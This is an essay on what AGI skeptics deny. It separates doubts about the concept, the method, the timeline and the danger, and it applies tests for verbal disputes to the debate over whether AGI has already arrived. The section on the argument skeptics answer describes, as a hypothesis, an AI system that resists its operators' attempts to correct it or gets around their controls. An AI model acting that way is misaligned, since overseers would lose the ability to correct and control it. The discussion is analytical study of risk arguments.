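# What AGI skeptics deny: the concept, the method, the timeline or the danger

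## Four claims behind the phrase "AGI is a myth"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Several AI companies say their goal is to build one, and some researchers warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Skeptics who call AGI a myth may mean that the concept makes no sense, that today's methods will not produce such a machine, that it is a long way off, or that a very capable machine would not be dangerous. Different evidence would refute each of these four claims.

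It is often hard to tell which claim a skeptic is making. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the AI industry, write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". The first statement, taken strictly, is about the concept. The second can be read in two ways. If the emphasis is on "particular", it means that no system now on sale or in development will turn into AGI, which is a claim about method (elsewhere in the essay, Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs that predict words from other words). If the emphasis is on "imminent", it is a claim about dates. A reader worried about AI might also find the essay reassuring, reasoning that something that does not exist cannot hurt anyone. Hanna and Bender never argue that capable AI would be harmless,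 though they do advise anyone who hears of the "promise or threat of AGI" to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven's position is also ambiguous. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". This could mean that the idea is incoherent or only that no one has achieved it yet.

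### The four denials

*Concept denial* is the claim that "general intelligence" names nothing definite that a machine could have or lack. For example, the critic Mueller called AGI "a meaningless concept" in 2024, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). An impressive machine would not by itself refute this claim, because a concept denier can accept everything the machine does and still refuse to sum it up in a single term. A definition would count against the claim if it were fixed before any testing and led people with opposite stakes in the answer to sort the same systems in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if knowing how a system was sorted also let them predict its performance on tasks that nobody had yet given it.

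*Method denial* is the claim that enlarging and refining today's kind of AI system will not produce AGI. These systems are mainly large language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A system of this kind that met whichever definition of AGI was being used would refute the claim. But the two sides have to agree beforehand how much refinement a system can undergo and still count as the same kind. Otherwise skeptics can attribute any success to a new method, while optimists can count any new method as a refinement.

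*Timeline denial* is the claim that AGI is possible but far off. No evidence can count against this claim until the skeptic says how far. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to AI risk, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report skeptics who think superintelligent machines are hundreds or even thousands of years away, while others might use "far off" to mean thirty years. If AGI arrived earlier than the skeptic predicted, that would refute the claim. Until then, the best evidence against it is progress that is faster than the skeptic forecast, on a measure the skeptic chose in advance.

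*Danger denial* is the claim that a highly capable AI system could not cause catastrophic harm. Only a catastrophe would decisively refute it, so the useful evidence before then comes from partial cases, such as a system that gets around its operators' controls or one that gives an amateur real help towards a weapon of mass destruction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites one such case. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to design poisons. It generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. A list of candidate molecules is still a long way from a weapon that someone has made and used, so this is evidence about one step only.

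Many people called deniers would not go as far as "could not." Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy draw a sensible distinction between denialists, who dismiss the idea that the dangers exist, and skeptics, who accept that AI could do harm but question how much. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand is a skeptic by this definition.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production run entirely by advanced AI, would destabilise a military stand-off between roughly equal powers, since each side would fear falling behind in a build-up that might take days. By AGI he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial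 or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they can replace people in this work. An argument that machines can never be conscious is therefore not an argument against AGI in its original sense.

Hardly anyone seems to have picked up the term. Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred the new name to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a thesis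 about whether machines have minds, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to a program like the chess computer Deep Blue. He did not love the new name, though, and concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. So Goertzel, who spread the term, granted early on much of what concept deniers now say against it, but he kept using it because some systems are more general than others.

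OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved the meaning towards economics when its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the abbreviation twelve times. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), uses it twice and doesn't define it, though the company's mission is still to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

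### Who argues with whom

Three groups make most of these arguments. The first, AI-ethics critics, study how AI harms people now, such as through biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. They object to both the AGI project and much of the work on AI safety. This group includes Hanna and Bender, and the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies. AI Now's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who talk loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

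Technical skeptics object to the engineering. According to the trade magazine R&D World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has built and sold an AI company, complained in an October 2025 keynote that society is placing enormous bets on "the premise that AGI is close". His complaint is about timing and investment, and someone who thinks AGI is possible can still make it.

Safety advocates, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, for example if humans lost control of it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could criticise the industry freely.

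These groups mostly encounter one another in newspapers, interviews and blog posts. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk) found hardly any scholarly work that carefully made the case against existential risk. This may be partly why the four claims get mixed up, since an interview leaves little room to separate them. The advocates mix them up too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort skeptical arguments by the mistake each supposedly involves, and they put both the doubt that current methods will scale and the doubt that intelligence is a single thing under one heading, roughly "we are unsure about something, so don't worry". The first doubt is a forecast about engineering, while the second is about the concept of intelligence, so engineering progress could not refute it.

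### The argument that the skeptics are answering

Safety advocates differ in the details, but most of them would accept something close to this:

1. People can build AI systems that match or exceed human beings across most or all cognitive tasks. (Concept deniers object here.)
2. They may do so soon. (Timeline deniers object here, and method deniers object to the usual evidence for it.)
3. Such systems may pursue aims that conflict with human interests, or people may use them to do harm. (Some danger deniers object here.)
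4. The harm could be catastrophic, up to and including human extinction. (The other danger deniers object here.)

Method denial challenges the evidence that AGI will arrive soon, but it doesn't directly reject any premise on the list, because none mentions a method. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio writes that human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks are likely if the trends of the last decade continue. A method denier replies that these are trends in one kind of system, which will stop short of human-level abilities.

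The third premise covers misuse and conflicting aims, which rest on different assumptions. The misuse argument is that AI could give small groups the expert knowledge they lack to make biological or chemical weapons. The argument about conflicting aims has more steps, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever final goal a system has, some intermediate goals will serve it, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. A system able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly and far surpass human ability. If its operators then found that it was not doing what they intended and tried to correct it, it would have a reason to resist. It would probably succeed if it were far better than people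 at planning and persuasion.

A skeptic can reject any step in this sequence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, disputes an early one. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If she is right, much of the argument about conflicting aims fails. The argument about misuse is unaffected, because a system that cares about nothing can still help someone make a pathogen. Concept denial also leaves the misuse argument intact. Swoboda and colleagues note that the scenario of conflicting aims typically assumes AGI or something beyond it, whereas the drug-design program that produced poisons was very narrow.

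Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report some skeptics' argument that the catastrophe depends on a series of conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. This is partly right, because all four premises must hold for a catastrophe to happen soon. But the third holds if either of its two parts does, and if only the second fails, the danger is merely postponed. A skeptic can also doubt every premise without ruling out the danger. If a skeptic gives each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent, which few people would accept for a risk of extinction.

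One popular objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from the harm AI does today. They doubt this, and see no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. The objection may be right, but it doesn't challenge any of the four premises, because such talk could be distracting or harmless whether or not they are true.

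### What follows from what

Denying the method does not entail denying the timeline. To get from "language models will not become AGI" to "AGI is far off", a skeptic also has to argue that no other method will arrive for a long time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the family of techniques behind today's language models, for decades, until suitable hardware helped to revive it in the 2010s. The method that replaces language models may also already exist, and it could succeed within a few years or stay neglected for another thirty. A skeptic can also deny the timeline but accept the method, believing that today's methods will eventually produce AGI but that shortages of chips, power or money will slow progress.

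Denying the timeline also doesn't entail denying the danger. A timeline denier has already conceded the first premise, that AGI is possible, and a machine that arrives in 2090 could be as destructive as one that arrives next year. A later arrival would leave more time to prepare, but that may not be enough because, as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out, working out how to make such systems safe could take longer than building them.

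Danger denial is compatible with even the shortest AGI timelines. At a White House event in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that a "golden age" was beginning. Someone who thought a golden age was the only possible outcome would believe in AGI while denying its danger.

Concept denial, unlike the other three claims, limits what else a person can say. Someone who calls AGI meaningless cannot consistently add that it is fifty years away, unless they mean on an opponent's definition. They then have to name the definition, because a machine that outperforms people at most paid work and a machine that can plan a battle may not arrive in the same decade. They can still say what they like about danger, because danger denial is a claim about highly capable systems and does not need the word "AGI".

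A milder view escapes the restriction. A skeptic can call AGI vague and still hold that nothing anybody would reasonably call AGI is close. "Bald" also lacks a precise meaning, yet a man with a full head of hair is not bald or about to become so. This is probably the fairest way to read Hanna and Bender's sentence, since it lets both halves be true. It also makes the second half an ordinary prediction that events could prove wrong.

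A skeptic may defend all four denials, each as a fallback for the one before: the term means nothing; if it does mean something, current methods will not produce AGI; if they will, it will take a century; and if it comes sooner, it will do no great harm. This is reasonable as long as the skeptic gives separate evidence for each claim. A disappointing new language model, for instance, is evidence about the method and perhaps the timeline, but it is almost no evidence about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea or what a more capable system could do in the wrong hands.

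## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Someone who says AGI is a myth and someone who says it has already arrived could both be right if they mean different things by "AGI". The skeptic may mean that no machine can do everything a person can, while the enthusiast may mean that chatbots now cope with most written tasks. Philosophers call this kind of apparent disagreement a verbal dispute.

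William James gave an example of a dispute about words in *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that it depends on what you mean by "going round". If you mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does. If you mean being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they see the two meanings.

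### What makes a dispute verbal

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this kind of remark into a method. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some expression in it means.

One can sometimes tell by asking each side for its definition and checking whether they agree once they use the same one. This works for the squirrel, but often nobody has a definition to give. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, though he knows that Linnaeus pointed to its lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales and be arguing only about the word "fish", even if neither could define it exactly.

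Chalmers thinks a dispute can be verbal even when both sides mean the same thing by a word, as long as one of them is mistaken about what it means. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. One person says she didn't lie. Another says she did, wrongly assuming that any false statement is a lie, and would take it back after a moment's thought. They agree about what Sue said and believed, so their dispute is about the word "lie". Many arguments about AGI may be like this, since people often use the term in whatever sense they suppose the experts use it.

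Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. If one person thought the animal on the trunk was a mouse, "the man goes round the squirrel" could start a factual dispute about what the animal was. So we can only ask whether the dispute over AGI is verbal between two particular people or camps, not whether it is verbal in general.

### The elimination test

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute has three steps:

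1. Bar the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, apart from one exception that comes up below.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, their dispute is about facts. Now suppose two astronomers agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours but disagree about whether it is a planet. Without the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about, so their dispute is probably about words. They might still disagree about whether science should respect tradition, and settling that might end the argument, but only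 by settling how to use the word "planet". Chalmers doesn't count that kind of disagreement as part of the original dispute. If the parties restate their dispute using another suspicious word, they can bar that word too and try again.

Safety advocates have their own version of this tool. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, imagines Albert and Barry arguing about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert claims that the tree generates acoustic vibrations, Barry claims that it generates no auditory experiences, and neither has reason to deny the other's claim.

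Many disputes take the form "What is X?", and for these Chalmers suggests giving each sense of the word its own subscript. For example, one person says that freedom is the ability to do what you want (freedom₁), and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices (freedom₂). They might still disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible for what they do, which would be a real disagreement. But if they agree that freedom₁ brings a limited kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would bring more, they were arguing about the word "freedom".

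A stubborn participant could ask, "Yes, but which one is *really* freedom?" Chalmers replies that this is a question about how people talk or think, which linguists and psychologists can answer. Nothing else about freedom depends on the answer. He suggests asking instead what we wanted the concept for, and then which candidates can serve that purpose.

A dispute can also be partly verbal, when the parties mean different things by a sentence and disagree about whether at least one of those things is true. People can also agree in words while disagreeing about the facts. For example, an investor and a safety advocate who both say that AGI is close may be imagining very different machines.

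### Where the test stops working

The exception concerns concepts so basic that we can't state the disagreement without them. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If we bar "conscious", they will say that the mouse "has experiences" or that "there is something it is like" to be one, which is the same idea. If we bar those phrases too, they can't state their disagreement, but they still disagree. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. He thinks the moral "ought" is probably another, because a Kantian and a consequentialist can agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether someone ought to do it.

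If "intelligence" were a bedrock concept, the elimination test would be little use for disputes about AGI. But Chalmers thinks people can rarely claim that a concept is bedrock. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". His tentative list of bedrock concepts includes consciousness, certain oughts and perhaps explanation, but not intelligence. Intelligence seems more like "car". Once we know what a system can do, how it does it and whether it is conscious, it's hard to see what else we would learn by hearing that it is intelligent. Some people think that nothing is intelligent unless it is conscious. Their disputes about intelligence can be bedrock disputes about consciousness, but then it would be clearer to argue about consciousness directly. Not everyone agrees that consciousness is bedrock, though. The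 philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no further question about its consciousness remains.

The test also helps little when the choice of word has consequences of its own. Whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal question, but the answer affects how people treat whoever did it. Laws and contracts raise the same problem. If a contract paid out on the day AGI arrived, lawyers could not settle a dispute over the date just by separating "AGI" into two senses, because they would still have to decide which sense the contract used.

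### Arguing about how to use a word

People who argue over a word with consequences may understand each other and still have a sensible reason to argue. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word differently and, by doing so, pushes for that usage. They seem to be arguing about the thing the word describes, but they are arguing about which concept the word should express.

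Plunkett and Sundell start from a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare, though they disown its stereotypes. A missionary lands on an island where people use "good" to praise, as he does, but they praise the bold and burly who collect many scalps, while he praises the meek. Hare thought the missionary and the islanders obviously disagree, and concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell argue that the two sides could mean different things and still disagree, because they want the word, and the approval it carries, to go to different people.

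Landrum discusses a less exotic case, the question of whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two people could know everything relevant about the horse and still disagree, perhaps because "athlete" is a term of respect and they differ over whether a horse can earn it. Chalmers also says that the question of how we ought to use a word can be perfectly substantive, and he borrows the phrase "the ethics of terminology" for it from the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

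Plunkett and Sundell argue that such negotiations are very common and that the speakers often don't realise they are in one. A rough test is to point out the two meanings. People who were merely confused will usually lose interest, while people who are negotiating will keep arguing about what the word should mean.

### Has AGI already arrived?

The method is easiest to judge on a real case. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose though far slower and less reliable than today's machines. But the claim was unusual in *Nature*, and the article soon drew a reply there.

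Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In their view, it requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, UC San Diego, lists four things they think it does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, and superhuman abilities.

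Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, as in Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed exchange. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they point out that few people reach the third.

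Their main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge other people. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do. They also set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun has defended against Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that this conclusion depends on redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and surroundings, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests, which developers can train their systems to pass.

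The history Marcus and his co-authors give is doubtful. Gubrud's 1997 definition was based on replacing people in industrial and military work, which makes it closer to the economic definitions they dismiss as later inventions than to their own. Gubrud's definition doesn't help Chen and colleagues much either. They compare today's models to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone asked it a question, and such an oracle couldn't do industrial work like running a mine. In any case, the word's history is evidence only of what it meant, not of what the models can do.

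On that, the two sides agree about a good deal:

- The models do well on tests in many different fields, including some very hard ones. Marcus and his co-authors accept that they have solved some open problems in mathematics.
- In controlled settings, people often can't tell a model's output from a person's.
- The models sometimes make things up and state them with confidence.
- They work differently from human minds.
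- Passing the Turing test, or any other single test, would not be conclusive.

We can now bar the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "intelligence", and define two replacements. AGI₁ is the ability to do most kinds of cognitive task about as well as an individual person, mistakes included. AGI₂ is competence that holds up when the task, the goal or the surroundings are new. Chen and colleagues say that the models have AGI₁, and Marcus and his co-authors say that they lack AGI₂. Both claims could be true, so if the two groups disagreed about nothing else, their dispute would be about words, like the one over the squirrel.

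But the dispute is only partly verbal. Chen told Johnson that the real question is whether the models display "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought", and he thinks they do. That is very close to saying that the models have AGI₂, which Marcus and his co-authors deny.

The clearest factual disagreement is about how well the models perform in unfamiliar situations. To test this, we could take a task at which models already match professionals and alter it in ways that professionals handle easily, such as leaving out some information or changing the goal halfway through. If Marcus and his co-authors are right, the models' performance should fall much further than the professionals'. If Chen and colleagues are right, it should fall only as much as we would accept in a person. The two sides would need to agree on the changes beforehand, but not on a definition of AGI.

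Marcus and his co-authors offer some evidence of this kind. They cite medical tests by Gu and colleagues (2025), in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. The first result suggests that the models were not getting their answers the way a doctor would, which is worrying, though it concerns 2025 models in one field. Their economic evidence is weaker. The studies they cite on how few workplace tasks AI can do reliably date from 2023, before the models Chen and colleagues were writing about. They also cite the economist Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but that forecast depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

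Marcus and his co-authors also describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to express doubt or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the uncertainty was pointed out in the material. Marcus and his co-authors present this as proof that similar behaviour can hide different processes. But answering confidently where a person would hesitate is a difference in behaviour, so Chen and colleagues should count it as evidence by their own standard. They reply to the general complaint about made-up answers by saying that people have false memories and often assert them confidently. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether a model's confidence predicts its mistakes as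 well as a person's does, which researchers can measure without using the word "intelligence".

Some critics think that behaviour could never be enough to show intelligence, because it also matters how the answers come about. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to the Turing test in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. In principle, a gigantic table that listed a suitable reply to every possible input could handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

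Suppose we grant this and stop using the word "intelligent". If the table would reply to everything as a person would, the only difference we can still point to is that the table looks up its answers, which everyone already knew. The remaining dispute is either about the word "intelligent" or about whether the table is conscious. The dispute about consciousness may be bedrock, meaning that it can't be restated in more basic terms.

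Maudlin's second point is stronger. In practice we see only some of a system's behaviour, and knowing how the system works can reasonably change what we expect from the rest. We know that other people have brains like ours, so a few good answers from a person can justify more confidence than the same answers from a machine. This isn't the bias that Chen and colleagues suggest it is. Marcus and his co-authors make a similar point with a 1964 experiment, in which pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs with people in them could also do it with new photographs. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. But if this is why the mechanism matters, the disagreement is again about how the models will perform on tasks nobody has tried yet.

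Other objections, about goals and bodies, are verbal, at least between these parties. Will Conner, another commenter, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals and pursue them. Chen and colleagues accept that present models, unlike humans, do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but they don't think intelligence requires this. They treat the lack of a body in the same way, pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, also commenting, noticed that this fits poorly with their starting definition. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those involve controlling a body, then counting them isn't biased towards humans. Story seems to be right about the definition, but neither side has changed its mind about what the models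 can do with a body.

### Why both sides want the word

If so much of this dispute is verbal, the two sides could use separate terms, such as "AGI₁" and "AGI₂". They probably don't because they are also negotiating about how to use "AGI" itself. Chen and colleagues compare the arrival of intelligent machines to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and say it should make us rethink our place in the world. That call would be less stirring if they had claimed only that language models meet a particular standard of breadth and depth. Marcus and his co-authors want to reserve the word for something more reliable, and they worry that companies have commercial reasons to weaken its meaning.

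Chen and colleagues also blame commercial interests, but for setting the standard for AGI too high. According to Johnson, they think industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because those would make money. Both complaints could be fair, since a company may gain from a low standard when it wants to announce AGI and from a high one when it wants to promise it.

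In *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger replying to Chen and colleagues objects less to their argument than to the question, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The slip matters because other people's arguments already use the longer phrase. Safety advocates, for instance, start from the premise that people can build AGI. If "AGI" here means AGI₁, and Chen and colleagues are right, that premise is already true. But the argument that such a machine might resist its operators also assumes that it pursues goals, and something like the Oracle at Delphi could have AGI₁ without pursuing any. An advocate who cites Chen and colleagues for the first premise therefore needs separate evidence that the machines will have goals, unless the argument is only that people might misuse them.

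## The claim that no intelligence is general

Chen and colleagues, who think AGI has already arrived, set aside the objection that no machine has general intelligence because nothing does, including people. If correct, this objection would refute their claim. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist. In February 2026, he and three co-authors set out the view at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality.

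### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that people are general because an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, handling objects and thinking abstractly. They argue that evolution gave us the skills we needed to survive, and that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven.

The other idea is that people can learn to specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer this one, because it is about learning, but they deny that people can learn just anything. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. It isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. In their view,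 both ideas are circular, because if generality is defined by what people can do, people are bound to count as general.

The charge of circularity is fair if "general" is defined as "like a human". But the Carlsen example shows only that people are limited at chess, which doesn't mean they can learn only a narrow range of skills. A chess program can beat Carlsen without being able to learn draughts or plumbing.

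LeCun gives better examples in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive. People once made careers of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers do much better. Science-fiction writers used to imagine testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which turned out to be hard for people but not for machines. People are bad at these useful tasks, so a standard based only on human abilities would miss some valuable work. This is a good reason not to treat human performance as the ceiling for AI, but it doesn't show that human abilities are narrow.

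### From AGI to SAI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by asking two questions. Must the system be able to do the tasks straight away, or only to learn them? And which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do? They then set three criteria for a good definition:

- **Feasible.** It must be possible, at least in theory, to build such a system.
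- **Consistent.** If the definition claims to be about generality, the system it describes must really be general.
- **Assessable.** There must be a clear way to measure progress.

They list seven definitions and find a fault in each. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which they call inconsistent because it leaves out physical tasks and anything beyond human ability. OpenAI defines it as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which they say can't be assessed because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

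Four of the seven fail for inconsistency only if "general" means "covering everything". People rarely use the word that way. A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner refers difficult cases to specialists. The AI researcher François Chollet has written that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. The phrase isn't contradictory, because generality can be a matter of degree, as height is. Goertzel made the same concession as Chollet and still kept the term "AGI".

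Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that this is only semantics. They reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to the overly modest goal of imitating people. That may be a good reason to stop using the word, but it isn't evidence about what machines can do. It is part of what Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word should be used.

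Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which they define as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. An SAI needs to be able to acquire new skills quickly rather than have them all at once, and they propose measuring progress by this speed.

SAI does not clearly meet Goldfeder and colleagues' own third criterion. A tester has to choose tasks to measure how fast a system learns, and a system that learns chemistry quickly may learn bricklaying slowly. Outside the range of human abilities, Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks with "utility", but they leave others to define it. Until someone does, two testers could rank the same systems differently, which is much the same problem that the paper finds in OpenAI's definition.

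### General or universal?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the idea makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

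Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and said that human brains and today's large AI models are both approximately Turing machines. He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess, science and the 747. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

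According to Benzinga, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is in theory as powerful as a Turing machine, but said that it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions (rules that assign an output to each input). Goldfeder and colleagues think it far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They also deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, and say that people have neither. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the phrase, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources.

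The comparison with Turing machines is weak evidence for Hassabis's view. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out any program, but so could a cheap laptop with unlimited memory, and nobody thinks this makes the laptop intelligent. Carrying out a program someone else wrote is also different from learning. His remark about inventing chess is much better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with limited brains in limited time. It suggests that skills that evolved for one purpose can serve very different ones.

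### What No Free Lunch proves

LeCun told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence because of the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of these in 1997. It applies to programs that search for the best value of an unknown function by checking one input at a time, without repeating any. All such programs do equally well on average across every possible function, counting each function equally.

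The smallest interesting case has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which allow four functions. Suppose we want to find an input with the value 1 in as few checks as possible, and we compare a program that checks *a* first with one that checks *b* first.

| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Looks needed, *a* first | Looks needed, *b* first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
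| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each program finds a 1 on its first look for two of the four functions, and by its second look for three. The program that starts with *b* finds a 1 one look earlier than the other program on f₂ and one look later on f₃.

Using the first result doesn't help either. If we look at *a* and see a 0, the function must be f₁ or f₂. One of these has a 0 at *b* and the other has a 1, so we have learned nothing about *b*. The same is true for any number of inputs. When every function is equally likely, we can't learn anything about the values we haven't seen from the ones we have, so no learning method can beat guessing.

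But the tie depends on the equal weights. Suppose that f₂ turns up half the time and the other three functions turn up a sixth of the time each. The program that starts with *b* then finds a 1 on its first look two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for the program that starts with *a*. These two programs tie only if f₂ and f₃ are equally common.

Real tasks are far from a uniform random sample of all possible functions. A patient with a temperature of 39.1 degrees usually needs much the same treatment as one with 39.2, which is why doctors can learn from experience. Under almost every possible rule for assigning treatments to temperatures, the treatment would instead change at random from one tenth of a degree to the next.

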